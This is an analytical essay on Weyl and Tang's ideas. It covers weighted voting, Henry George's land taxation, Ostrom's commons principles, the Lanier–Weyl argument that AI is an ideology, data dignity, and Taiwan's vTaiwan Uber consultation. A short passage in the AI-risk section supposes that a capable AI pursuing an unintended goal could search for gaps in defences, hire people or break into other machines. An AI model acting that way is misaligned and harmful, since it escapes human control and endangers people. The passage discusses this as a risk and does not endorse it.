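Dewey is also an awkward ally for people who design voting rules, because he thought it somewhat futile to discuss political machinery before a scattered public could recognise its own interests. He held that community, in its deepest sense, must always be a matter of face-to-face talk, and he doubted that remote associations based on occupation could replace local ones. Weyl and Tang leave these reservations out of their chapter. Dewey also asked experts for facts and left policy to others. Weyl and Tang give these experts a larger role and rename them "mirrors", meaning leaders such as union organisers or the founders of rural electricity cooperatives, who show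 a new public that it exists and then step back.

### Counting groups as well as people

Simmel and Dewey together give a reason to doubt a plain majority count. Support from 10,000 people in one tight circle differs from support from 10,000 people spread over a hundred circles, but a plain count treats them the same. Weyl and Tang want rules that account for the difference.

A simple rule of this kind would give each group a weight equal to the square root of its membership. A group of 100 would have a weight of 10, and a group of 4 would have a weight of 2. Each member of the small group would then have a weight of 0.5, five times the 0.1 of each member of the large group. This conflicts with the principle of one person, one vote. Groups could also cheat by splitting up. If a group of 100 split into 25 groups of 4, its total weight would rise from 10 to 50. Somebody therefore has to decide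 which groups are real, which gives that person or body a good deal of power.

Some democracies already depart from equal votes. Wyoming and California each elect two senators, though California has nearly seventy times as many people, and some countries guarantee religious communities or parties a share of power. Weyl and Tang cite both arrangements in a note and admit that such cases are few, controversial and under pressure to move towards one person, one vote.

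Dewey gives them better support. He saw no "sanctity" in universal suffrage or majority rule, which he regarded as devices that had met the needs of their time. But he also thought history had settled that a community must share in choosing its governors. The objection loses most of its force if a weighted count only sets an agenda or divides a charity's money, and an equal vote still makes the law, but it stands in a binding election. A candidate who would have won an equal count needs a reason to accept defeat, and it will be hard to persuade her that her supporters' votes should count for less because they know one another well.

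### Henry George and the value of land

Henry George, the American author of *Progress and Poverty* (1879), asked who creates the value of property. He imagined a settler who claims a plot on an open savannah where all the land is equally good. Later settlers live nearby for company and to share a school and a well. After a few generations, the first family owns the centre of a city and is enormously rich, though it did little except arrive early. George argued that the community had created this value and should tax it away.

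Weyl and Tang ask who, on this reasoning, should own the value of land in the San Francisco Bay Area. The homeowners were lucky to be there when the computer industry grew up around them. The cities tend to block development. Stanford and Berkeley contributed a lot, but with federal money and help from other universities. National defence and research spending probably mattered more than anything California did, and the software industry is global. Giving the value to the whole world would require a world government to receive it, and by the same logic that government would end up managing everything. Weyl and Tang conclude that the value should belong, in differing degrees, to all these overlapping bodies.

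They give no method for working out the degrees, and their own economics shows why it is difficult. Suppose a university and a city would create no land value separately but create 100 million dollars' worth together. Removing either one would lose the whole 100 million, so paying each what it added would take 200 million. Weyl and Tang use "supermodularity" to mean that the whole exceeds the sum of its parts, and they think markets supply too little of such goods. *Beyond Public and Private*, by Siddarth, Prewitt and Weyl, argues that technology is making these goods more common and that private firms can capture them. The best-known formula for dividing a joint gain, the Shapley value from game theory, averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. It would give the university and the city 50 million dollars each. But people disagree about which formula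 is fair, so they have to settle the shares politically, and Weyl and Tang suggest using their new voting systems to do so.

The tax is easier to design. Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Chinese Republic, proposed that owners declare the value of their land, pay tax on that figure and sell at that price on demand. At a rate of 2 per cent, an owner who declares 500,000 dollars pays 10,000 a year. Declaring 300,000 would save 4,000 a year, but the owner could then be made to sell the land for 300,000. Weyl and Tang accept that such a scheme needs further rules to protect stability. They would also give communities some say over how owners use and dispose of land, and a share of the income.

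They also rely on the Henry George Theorem, roughly the result that well-designed taxes of this sort can pay for all the subsidies that supermodular investments need. If a school costs 10 million dollars and raises the value of nearby land by 12 million, a land tax could in principle cover the school's cost.

### Ostrom: shared resources without a single owner

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, studied who should manage what a community owns, a question George said little about. *Ostrom's central idea* (2012), an obituary essay, singles out her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, which covers forests, fishing grounds, grazing land and water.

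Many economists had expected users to ruin shared resources. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner 100 dollars but does 200 dollars of damage to the grass. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 20 dollars, and comes out 80 ahead. If all ten herders add a cow, each earns 100, bears 200 and ends up 100 worse off. The usual remedies were to divide the pasture into private plots or put the state in charge.

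Ostrom found groups that managed shared resources themselves, without privatizing them or handing them to the state. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey listed their fishing sites, drew lots for them each September and moved along one site a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. For centuries, farmers around Valencia in Spain have taken irrigation disputes to a court of fellow farmers that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral. Japanese villages hired guards for their common forests and let them demand cash and sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules.

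The detailed rules differed from place to place, so Ostrom looked for broader features that lasting systems shared. She arrived at eight, which an essay on P2P Foundation's blog calls "core design principles":

1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits are in proportion to their costs.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
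4. Monitors, who are users or answer to them, watch the resource and how people use it.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. Outside governments respect the users' right to organise.
8. In larger systems, small groups work inside bigger ones, each with its own tasks.

Ostrom also studied failures, such as fisheries where too many boats chased too few fish, and found that those groups met few of the principles. But she had drawn the principles from much the same cases, so this finding did not yet test them. Her later research in Nepal is stronger evidence. She and her colleagues compared well over a hundred irrigation systems and found that those run by farmers generally delivered water more fairly and produced more food than those run by government agencies.

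The eighth principle leads to polycentric governance, which is what Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent called rule by many overlapping decision-making bodies. American city regions have dozens of separate police forces, water boards and school districts, and reformers in the 1960s wanted to merge them. Elinor Ostrom compared police departments and found that small and medium-sized ones served similar neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, though crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale. For property, this suggests that a village could run its own well while a regional body manages the river.

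Weyl and Tang do not name Elinor Ostrom in *Connected Society* or *Social Markets*, where her work would fit best. They come closest in a note to *Social Markets*, where they observe that people have pooled resources without a state or a market since Palaeolithic times. They treat this as an exception to the rule that public goods go undersupplied, whereas Ostrom spent decades explaining when such pooling succeeds. These chapters, at least, offer much stronger evidence that their theory resembles hers than that they drew on it.

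Ostrom's work would also have brought them into conflict with George. A fishing village that shuts out newcomers can satisfy all eight of her principles. *The Meaning, Prospects, and Future of the Commons*, a critique from George's side, argues that her work has no concept of justice and deals in joint rights, which belong to the members of a group, instead of equal rights.

The more common objection is that Ostrom's cases were mostly small and stable. *Governing Complexity* (2017) acknowledges that much of the research concerns villages or city regions, but maintains that polycentric governance also offers ways to cope with climate change. Ostrom worked on global problems later in her career, and the *Introduction to Volume 4* of her collected papers lists obstacles that villages do not face. International agreements usually need unanimity, and there is only one planet on which to learn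 by trial and error. Thessfeld, McGinnis and Cole (2024), in *Dangers of Commonism, or Ostrom vs. the Commonizers*, add that scholars could define the resource and its owners fairly easily for traditional natural resources, but have more trouble doing so for newer kinds of commons.

Her supporters reply that small groups can join into larger systems. *The Environmental Optimism of Elinor Ostrom* describes largely successful polycentric management of the greater sage-grouse, a bird of the western United States. The climate is a harder case. A chapter on her work, reprinted on the website GEO, finds many of her principles in the 2015 Paris Agreement but calls it fragile and in danger of unravelling.

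Digital resources also differ from fish in that any number of people can copy a program without using it up, so the problem is much more how to pay for the work than how to prevent overuse. Ostrom's villagers knew one another and expected to stay. Members of an online group may leave within a week or join under several names, which makes her first principle, knowing who belongs, the hardest to meet.

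## The argument that AI is an ideology and not a technology

Companies train AI models on text, pictures and computer code that millions of people made, mostly without pay or any say in the result. *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, a 2020 WIRED essay by Weyl and Jaron Lanier, focuses on these people. Lanier is a computer scientist at Microsoft who helped to develop virtual reality. He and Weyl objected to the goal that "AI" stands for, a machine that works without people and eventually replaces them. They had no objection to the software itself, and thought engineers could use the same techniques for a better goal.

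### The argument step by step

Their reasoning has five steps:

1. The systems called AI depend on people, who write the texts, label the pictures and correct the output.
2. The label "AI" gives the machine the credit, so the public forgets those people and companies need not pay them.
3. Engineers could describe and build the same systems as a way for people to work together.
4. The pursuit of autonomous machines concentrates money and power in the hands of the few who run them.
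5. Governments and companies should therefore change the goal, and build technology that makes people more capable.

Lanier gave his best example of the hidden work before the essay, in *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). He recounted how researchers spent about three decades trying and failing to find a compact program that could translate between two languages with little more than their dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere tried matching phrases against a huge stock of existing human translations, and the results were good enough to use. Because slang and news change daily, the services then had to keep gathering new examples from millions of translators, who did not know they were contributing. Lanier pointed out that translators' pay fell even though, unlike the makers of buggy whips after cars arrived, they were still needed. He compared the arrangement to a religion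 in which people build pyramids for a god and the priests benefit.

The essay opens with a common fear that China will win the race to superhuman AI because it collects data freely and directs resources from the centre, and that the West must therefore give up privacy to compete. According to the summary in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020), Lanier and Weyl drew attention instead to the workers whom China pays to label data, and presented a data cooperative in Taiwan as another way to organise the work. Taiwan suits their argument because it faces more pressure from Beijing than any other democracy, yet its citizens still help to decide how the government uses technology.

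Taiwan's example answers part of the fear. It is good evidence that a democracy can use data without copying China, but Taiwan has not tried to build superhuman AI, so its experience is not evidence of what would happen to a democracy whose rival built it first. Taiwan's factories also make most of the advanced chips that both sides of the race depend on.

### Three faults and three aims

A year later, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) presented a fuller academic version of the argument. Its seven authors included Weyl, Danielle Allen and Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher. The paper criticized the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory for three faults: competition with humans, autonomy and centralization.

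A laboratory that measures progress by whether its machine matches a person will tend to build substitutes for people. Videoconferencing would fail such a test because it copies no human ability, yet it lets people do things they could not do before. Siddarth and colleagues add that human level is the worst target. A machine much worse than a person replaces hardly anyone, but near human level, employers start to replace workers with machines even though the gain in output is small. Acemoglu still held a version of this view in October 2025, when Bloomberg's *How 'Meh' AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* reported that he feared "so-so automation", such as self-checkout kiosks, more than AI powerful enough to take everyone's jobs. His reason was that very powerful AI would at least raise productivity. Siddarth and colleagues recommend the example of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts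 the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at that task, and the predictions help medical researchers do their own work.

Their case against autonomy is that intelligence belongs to societies more than to individuals. Early humans with brains like ours improved their stone tools very slowly until they had ways to communicate and remember as a group. They also argue that a system facing a problem too large to describe in full does better to consult others than to work everything out alone. For example, a full description of one student's preferences over every possible timetable for one university term would need more storage than all the computers on earth have.

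Siddarth and colleagues show that intelligence depends on interaction with others, which is a good argument against a solitary mind. The others need not be human, though, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model, let them consult one another and give them a shared memory.

They compare OpenAI's centralization with that of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. By their count, Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in one year, when OpenAI had about 150 employees. That is nearly $7 million per employee, which they say roughly matches Soviet investment per Gosplan employee in 1975. They rewrite OpenAI's mission as a promise that "universal central planning" will benefit all of humanity.

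They blame this concentration on the goal of building an autonomous machine. A laboratory that wants credit for such a machine, they reason, has a motive to put more resources into it and involve fewer people. Cost seems to me a simpler explanation. A large model needs enormous amounts of data and computing power whether its maker thinks of it as a mind or as a collaboration, and few organisations can afford them.

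Siddarth and colleagues offer an aim to replace each fault.

| Fault | Aim | Some of their proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Human competition | Complementarity: technology adds to what people and institutions can already do | Design systems that support workers, and study afterwards what each technology did to jobs |
| Autonomy | Participation: people take part in setting goals as well as in reaching them | Pay for data and labour, and give communities a say over models built from their data |
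| Centralization | Mutualism: many separate projects build on one another | Make companies report how a technology shifts wealth and power, as they report on the environment |

Taiwan is again the most ambitious case. Siddarth and colleagues say that more than half of its citizens have used vTaiwan or Join, a government platform for public proposals. They also say that a network of small air-quality sensors owned by citizens and businesses outperformed centralized ones. The study they cite for the sensors combined them with official monitoring stations, so it is better evidence for cooperation between citizens and the state than for doing without a central authority.

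Their economic evidence, like that in *Plurality*, is about older automation. They cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that automation explains 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in American wage inequality over recent decades. They concede that this automation did not use the tools that people now call AI, and trace it to robotics that grew out of AI research in the 1980s.

Siddarth and colleagues argue that AI, and not only capitalism, is to blame for all this. They say social media companies maximised clicks and time on the site, which are poor measures even of long-run profit, and that engineers chose those measures because software can optimise them easily. If so, Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it, would hurt shareholders as well as users.

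### Data dignity

Lanier returned to the subject in 2023, after ChatGPT had made it famous. His New Yorker essay *There Is No A.I.* argued that there are ways to control the new technology, but people must first stop mythologizing it. Explaining the title to UnHerd, he said that a model such as GPT is "a giant mash-up of human expression", and that people who see it as a new form of social collaboration have more ways to deal with it than people who see it as an alien.

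His main practical proposal is data dignity, which means that people should get credit when a model uses their data, and pay when their contribution is valuable. According to UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), a description of one of his talks, software would calculate each output's provenance, or how much particular inputs influenced it. If a chatbot said something menacing, the calculation might show that it was parodying a soap opera or fan fiction, and engineers could then reduce that source's influence. If the output was valuable, the same calculation would show whom to pay.

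It is hard to calculate how much each contributor should be paid. Suppose a thousand people have explained the same fact equally well, and an answer that relies on it earns a dollar. Removing any one of them from the training data would not change the answer, so a rule that pays each person for the difference they made would pay them all nothing, even though the model could not have answered without the group. The same rule would have overpaid the university and the city that created land value together. The Shapley value would give each of the thousand people a tenth of a cent. To calculate it exactly for a real model, engineers would have to retrain the model with countless combinations of contributors missing, so they can only estimate it.

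Paying people by influence would therefore favour those who know something rare. A specialist in an obscure disease might earn a useful sum, while someone who had written ordinary emails for thirty years would get almost nothing. That may be fair, but it makes data dignity a poor substitute for wages if a great many people lose their jobs to AI.

Supporters still present data dignity as an alternative to a basic income. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises an essay by Vi Hart, who had come to think that talk of a basic income lets companies avoid paying for data work they need. Hart describes the market for data as a monopsony, in which buyers have the power to set the price. Siddarth and colleagues also doubt that companies which share so little power now will share their wealth later. Their doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to data dignity, because a law that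 made those companies pay contributors would need as much political force as a tax.

AI laboratories already pay for expertise that they cannot copy from the web. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) mentions Mercor, a start-up that finds doctors, lawyers, physicists and software engineers to prepare training data for them. By late 2025 investors valued Mercor at 10 billion dollars, and its revenue was running at 500 million a year. Bender stresses that the brokers profit handsomely while the work stays precarious. The experts get a fee, but not the credit and share of earnings that Lanier had in mind for when a model later uses what they taught it.

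### Two allied views

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and two colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion close to Lanier's without calling AI an ideology. They group large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. One of the four, the sociologist James Evans, had also worked on *How AI Fails Us*.

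Their best comparison is between a language model and a market price. A copper buyer doesn't need to know that a mine has flooded or that a factory has doubled its orders, because the price summarizes both. But such summaries leave out a lot, and the omissions can do harm. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables, paid little attention to housing and missed the approaching crisis. A language model also summarizes, in its case an enormous body of text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

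Lanier wants the idea of collaboration to make AI less frightening. Farrell and colleagues improve on his version in one respect, by pointing out that markets and bureaucracies changed the world for good and ill. Societies had to work for a long time to build libel law, deposit insurance and much else they needed to live with such technologies.

Bender is more hostile to the technology. She argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his co-authors coined the term for a grant proposal, and it now covers programs that predict how proteins fold, play chess, match faces and supposedly spot criminals from photographs. A customer impressed by a chatbot may therefore trust an unrelated face-matching system. She also collects cases in which "automation" conceals workers. For example, the robotaxis of the company Cruise needed human help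 every four to five miles, according to a 2023 report.

Bender and Lanier agree about AI's hidden workers but disagree about nearly everything else. Lanier loves the software and wants people to see it as joint work. Bender thinks language models only manipulate the form of words, and that readers imagine a mind behind the words. People did the same with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions. Its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

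### What AI in 2026 does to the argument

AI models now work for long stretches as agents, planning tasks, using other software and correcting their own mistakes with little supervision. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. These developments challenge the description of AI as human collaboration, but how far they do so depends on which of its two claims is considered. The first is that the models depend on what people made. The second is that they can therefore only rearrange it.

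The claim that AI depends on people has held up fairly well. Developers still train models on human writing and pay experts for more. Lanier has not changed his mind. Boran (2026) reports in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* that Lanier, in a June 2026 interview, compared a language model to Wikipedia, except that its contributors are less visible and far fewer of them volunteered.

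But AI systems vary in how much they depend on human examples. In 2017, more than two years before the WIRED essay, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, and surpassed every human player. Developers now do something similar with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A few engineers still choose the goal and build the checker, but data dignity was meant for the millions of people who supplied examples. The more a model learns from its own attempts, the less of its output anyone can trace to those people.

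The second claim is wrong. A model could not have copied the proof of an open problem from its training data, because nobody had written one. Lanier told UnHerd in 2023 that GPT programs contain no representation of ideas, and Bender still doubts that language models reason. Perhaps they are right about what goes on inside the models, but a proof is valid if each step follows, whatever its maker understood. A mathematician also builds on centuries of other people's work, and nobody calls the result a mash-up. Siddarth and colleagues should accept this comparison, since they say that all intelligence is social.

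Farrell and colleagues were more careful, allowing that an artificial system might one day be an intelligent agent. It would have to act in a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and devise new goals. They also wrote that large models are no more agents than library card catalogues are, and that more data and computing power would not change this. Unlike a card catalogue, however, a system that runs a program, reads the error message, changes its theory of the fault and tries again does much of what is on their list. Whether such a system devises new goals is doubtful, because people still assign most tasks. The comparison with print and markets remains useful for thinking about AI's effects on society.

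In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, Lanier wrote that viewing AI as a creature and viewing it as a collaboration are equivalent from a strictly technical standpoint. If so, no mathematical feat by an AI can refute his view, because both views predict the same feats. For the same reason, his view cannot reassure anyone about what AI will do. His further claim that AI "is not here to replace people" does not follow from a choice between two equivalent descriptions.

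AI's ability to prove theorems does not refute the claim about aims, because it cannot show that companies ought to build machines that replace people. Better machines also make the worry about who controls them more pressing. In 2021 Siddarth and colleagues could call the pursuit of autonomous AI unproductive as well as dangerous, which implied that society would lose little by stopping, but stopping now would mean losing a tool that proves theorems.

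It has also become harder to say which technology serves which aim. Siddarth and colleagues gave some credit to Copilot, which suggested code while a programmer typed, because it kept a person in the work. Tools of this kind now take on whole programming tasks as agents. Nobody had to decide to abandon complementarity, because an assistant requires less human help as it improves. Licklider expected the partnership he proposed between people and computers to end in much the same way.

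Some economists doubt that society can choose the direction of technology. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that it can. The blogger Noah Smith wrote in his *Book review* that this central claim was poorly supported and that the historical examples did not fit it. The early internet is a better example, but the field was small then and depended on public money, whereas AI companies have far more money of their own.

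### Whether a new name makes AI safer

A critic can accept the points about hidden labour and still think that Lanier has missed the danger. A system that plans well, can act on the world and pursues a goal nobody intended is dangerous whether people call it a creature or a collaboration. His 2014 talk drew this response at once. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argued that some participants had misunderstood the usual case for worrying about AI and had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in the same discussion that the worry is about machines that are very good at making decisions and have been given the wrong objective, and has nothing to do with machine consciousness.

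Lanier offered a thought experiment about cheap flying drones that kill people. He asked whether it would matter if terrorists, an AI or a random process sent them out, and answered that the drones are the problem and the AI is a distraction. Controlling drones is sensible, but who or what sends them also matters a great deal. Police can arrest terrorists, and a random process does not look for gaps in the defences. A capable AI could search for gaps without tiring, and if it lost its drones it might hire people or break into other machines. There is no single device to ban when an agent works through the internet.

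He gave a better answer in 2023, when UnHerd asked whether his new description was just a way for people to comfort themselves. He said it leaves them with more to do, because people who see human work in AI have to trace that work, explain it and take responsibility for it, whereas believers in an alien mind can simply be in awe. He still thought we might "confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". He compared this danger to the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed hundreds of people. He blamed how Boeing sold and documented the software and trained pilots to use it, and thought the software itself had probably been useful.

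The crashes only partly support his argument. Boeing did keep pilots badly informed, but the software also relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down when that sensor failed. Boeing had to change both the code and the training before the aircraft returned to service. AI will probably need both kinds of change too, and a better description of it only gives people a reason to start making them.

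*How AI Fails Us* answers the critic more directly, because it would change what the AI system does. Siddarth and colleagues think the risk comes from systems that pursue ambitious goals with few limits, so they would build systems with narrow tasks and constant links to people. They welcome Stuart Russell's later proposal that a machine should stay uncertain about its goals and keep checking with humans. They would go further, because people are also unsure of their goals and work them out by talking to one another. This approach depends on people who can judge what the machine proposes and are willing to wait while they do so. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, but no such check exists for an economic policy. A rival that lets its agents act without asking will also move faster.

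## Taiwan: from the g0v hackers to vTaiwan

In 2012 the Taiwanese government ran an advertisement for its economic recovery plan that asked citizens to stand with the government but explained nothing about the plan. According to European Democracy Hub, the advertisement was one of two incidents that provoked programmers into founding g0v. The group's Mandarin name, *linshi zhengfu*, suggests a provisional government, hinting that the real one was not quite legitimate.

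g0v set out to do parts of the government's job better. As Tang explains it, a visitor to the environment agency's website could change the "o" in "gov" to a zero and arrive at a g0v version, with the same information in clearer charts and with ways to take part. Members had to release their work under open licences, so an agency that liked a rebuilt site could adopt it, and some did. Tang worked on the education ministry's dictionary. In its account of its first year, g0v also lists welfare directories and tools for following the news and the legislature.

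### The Sunflower occupation

In March 2014 students broke into the legislature and occupied it for about three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. g0v volunteers ran the network and the live video. They had practised ten days earlier at a march against nuclear power. Tang recalls in *0th Sunflower Digital Camp* that they set up wireless routers there that they had brought from home. At the previous year's march, the single connection had been so overloaded that reporters could not send their stories.

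By the end of the occupation, according to Tang, about twenty civil society organisations had agreed on a coherent set of demands, which is rare for such protests. The legislature never ratified the trade agreement. Late in 2014 the government declared open data and public participation national policy, and the cabinet hired Tang as a "reverse mentor", a young adviser to older ministers.

In December Jaclyn Tsai, the minister who handled digital law, went to a g0v hackathon and proposed a neutral platform where online communities could discuss policy. Tang's *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy* describes how g0v contributors and the government started vTaiwan together in 2015. vTaiwan combined online discussion with live-streamed meetings between officials, companies and citizens. Tang helped to run its most famous case, on Uber, as both a volunteer and a paid adviser.

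### The Uber consultation

Uber registered a Taiwanese company in April 2013 and recruited people without professional licences to carry passengers in their own cars. Taxi organisations protested, and the highway authority began to fine Uber in September 2014. When vTaiwan took up the dispute the next summer, its usual process did not work. Tang has said that this process drew its legitimacy from all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing on a working group. The organisers turned to an open poll on Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on one another's short statements and groups those who vote alike.

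The poll ran for about a month from mid-July 2015. *Polis*, a paper by the software's makers (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), reports that the facilitators invited groups of taxi and Uber drivers, posted on social media, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women in different parts of the country. They stopped recruiting when they thought they had enough people to gauge public sentiment. The participants were varied but not representative of the population, because they selected themselves and most Taiwanese did not discuss politics online. The Taipei Times (2015) reported a survey in which only 7.5 per cent of respondents had expressed an opinion online about the government's performance.

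Published turnout figures range from about 1,700 to nearly 5,000. *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng's independent study of the daily voting records, counts 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. Shareable reports 3,000 participants. *Independent Research* (2022), a student project, lists a Polis report with 4,844 participants, but with only 1,275 people in opinion groups and not many more votes than Moats and Tseng found. The larger totals probably include people who opened the page but hardly voted, so about 1,700 is the best figure for those who took part. About 1,240 of them cast at least the seven votes Polis needs to place someone in a group, and only about 100 people wrote statements.

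The organisers asked whether UberX, the service that used private cars, needed to obey the same laws as taxi and rental companies. Small and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions, and Moats and Tseng suspect this one encouraged two opposing camps. The software showed four opinion groups on the first official day and two by the third, one broadly for Uber and one against. Yet many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked Uber's low prices and flexible work, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted stricter insurance.

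The moderators also had considerable influence. One of them wrote the first ten statements, and they kept only 98 of the 196. Several people complained at length that the ministry had ordered Uber to stop and then failed to enforce the order. A moderator deleted these complaints, possibly because of their length, and probably wrote the short version that replaced them. The short version added that citizens did not need to express opinions on the matter, and it received more negative votes than any other statement.

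The detailed results come from Uber's own analysis, which vTaiwan published as *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告*. Uber had an interest in the outcome, but Small and colleagues also found broad support for most of these themes in both camps.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | People who voted on it |
|---|---|---|
| The government should meet Uber's challenge by improving taxi supervision and ratings, so that taxis match Uber's quality | 95% | 233 |
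| Vetting, passenger protection and drivers' rights all matter, and safety comes first | 94% | 471 |
| UberX cars should carry passenger liability insurance | 92% | 555 |
| Laws should suit the times and the technology | 91% | 396 |
| Transport rules should be fair and not protect vested interests | 86% | 429 |

Hardly anyone would vote against safety or modern laws. The 95 per cent support for improving taxis came from only about 220 people, because most participants never voted on that statement. The demand for insurance was more useful because it specified something Uber should do. People still disagreed on the question that had started the dispute. Among those who had used Uber, 81 per cent thought its existing protections were good enough for it to operate, compared with 34 per cent of those who had not.

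### Face to face

On 27 August the organisers brought the parties together at the Executive Yuan, the seat of the cabinet. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2015), transport, tax and commerce officials sat with academics, Uber's managers and lawyer, representatives of the Taiwan Taxi fleet and the chairman of Taipei's taxi association. The chairman complained that he had arrived in a taxi and was not allowed to drive it in. Nearly 200 people watched online. The facilitator presented six joint recommendations from the poll and admitted that some of them conflicted.

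Uber and the transport ministry drew opposite conclusions from the same results. Uber's managers said the public wanted new rules. The existing ones required a rental fleet to have NT$5 million in capital and ten new cars, which they said made no sense for a parent who drove between school runs. The ministry's official said Uber's service was not sharing, because Uber set the fares, dispatched the cars and sent drivers on trips they would not otherwise have made. He said Taipei already had too many taxis and their drivers were among the country's low earners. He would welcome Uber into the taxi trade on the same terms as everyone else.

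Uber also advertised NT$20 million of extra accident insurance. A critic repeatedly asked which company provided it but got no name. Uber's lawyer eventually promised to send the policy to Tsai's office. Taiwan Taxi's managers said they could outdo Uber if the law let them charge more for better service.

Tang later told a neater version, in which each party makes a concession in turn and the transport minister agrees to a new class of taxi. No transport minister appears in the August transcript, and the official who did speak said the government was already working on better-paid, high-grade taxis. Tang has summarised the consensus as requiring Uber to pay tax, display its registration and provide proof of insurance. She added that UberX had not yet met these requirements. By her account, the government ratified the points in August 2016 and held the participants to what they had said on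 the live stream.

### What the rules did

Nothing legally obliged Uber to keep its promises. Taxi drivers protested again in 2016. In 2020 the Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates officials, reviewed the affair. It found that the ministry had met repeatedly to bring Uber under regulation, tax and insurance rules, but that Uber never took concrete steps.

In December 2016, the ministry launched "diversified taxis", which passengers book through an app. These taxis are not allowed to be yellow or pick people up on the street, but their owners can set fares within an approved range. The app must show the driver's identity, passenger ratings and an estimated fare. A few days later, in January 2017, a new law raised the maximum fine for unlicensed transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, more than US$800,000. Uber stopped service on 10 February and came back in April with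 licensed rental-car companies as partners, as Fortune (2017) reported.

Most taxi owners did not join the new category, which had only 1,865 vehicles by the end of 2018. Uber stayed out too, because the rental companies could hire drivers and carry passengers on short trips much as before. The Control Yuan called this a taxi business disguised as car rental and blamed the ministry for failing to foresee it. In June 2019 the ministry required such rentals to last at least an hour.

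This time Uber complained that the ministry had left drivers, rental companies, passengers and platforms out of the consultation. Uber's *Service Continues* is a company statement made during the dispute, but it describes a very different procedure from the one in 2015. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2019) objected that the "Uber clause" put business before consumers and would push drivers underground. After the ministry let diversified taxis charge the fare quoted in the app, without a meter, Uber agreed in October 2019 to work with taxi fleets.

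By February 2020 there were 9,934 diversified taxis, 10.7 per cent of the total, and 3,798 of them had been Uber rental cars. The result looks a lot like the statement that won 95 per cent support in 2015. Passengers can now get a taxi with Uber's ratings and advance prices, from a licensed driver. But the ministry was considering better taxis before it heard the poll results, and Uber gave way only after it lost its loophole and was threatened with enormous fines. The Control Yuan never mentions vTaiwan. At most, the consultation helped officials see which settlement the public would accept and gave them some cover for insisting on it.

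Another benefit, Tang says, is that care workers in rural areas can form cooperatives and use the same law to drive elderly people to hospital. Several speakers in 2015 had suggested trying Uber in remote districts first. But five years later, only 93 diversified taxis operated outside the six largest municipalities.

### Twenty-six issues

Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* credits vTaiwan with letting more than 200,000 people help shape 26 pieces of national legislation. A 2018 paper that Tang co-wrote claimed only that vTaiwan had discussed 26 issues and that more than 80 per cent of them, or at least 21, had led to decisive government action. That action could be a guideline or an official announcement as well as a law, and the people who did the counting had a stake in the result.

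The figure of 200,000 is doubtful as a count of active participants. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, also gives this figure but doesn't explain whom it includes. If each of the 26 issues had attracted as many voters as Uber did, the total would be about 45,000.

Noveck's essay laments vTaiwan's decline. She had feared that its early success would not last, and she quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who co-created vTaiwan, as saying that the government had not used it for any major decision since 2018. He said legislators did not take it seriously because nobody had to adopt its recommendations. A binding vote would have been worse, since 1,700 self-selected people have no right to make law for 23 million. Requiring the government to respond publicly to the recommendations, with reasons, would have avoided both problems.

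vTaiwan also relied on friends in office. Tsai left the government in 2016, and an issue could not get far unless a ministry was willing to discuss it. The organisers accepted only topics for which most of the people affected were already online. This suited crowdfunding and Uber, but it ruled out many of the subjects that matter most to poorer and older people. The facilitator joked at the Uber meeting that vTaiwan would never take up marijuana.

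### Tang in government

Tang joined the cabinet in October 2016 and concentrated on changing how ministries work. Each ministry appointed participation officers, civil servants who deal with the public on policy. She supported an annual presidential hackathon, which used quadratic voting to choose among projects. When masks ran short in early 2020, the government released pharmacies' stock figures as open data, and volunteer programmers quickly built maps showing where to buy masks. Tang was the first head of the Ministry of Digital Affairs, from 2022 to May 2024.

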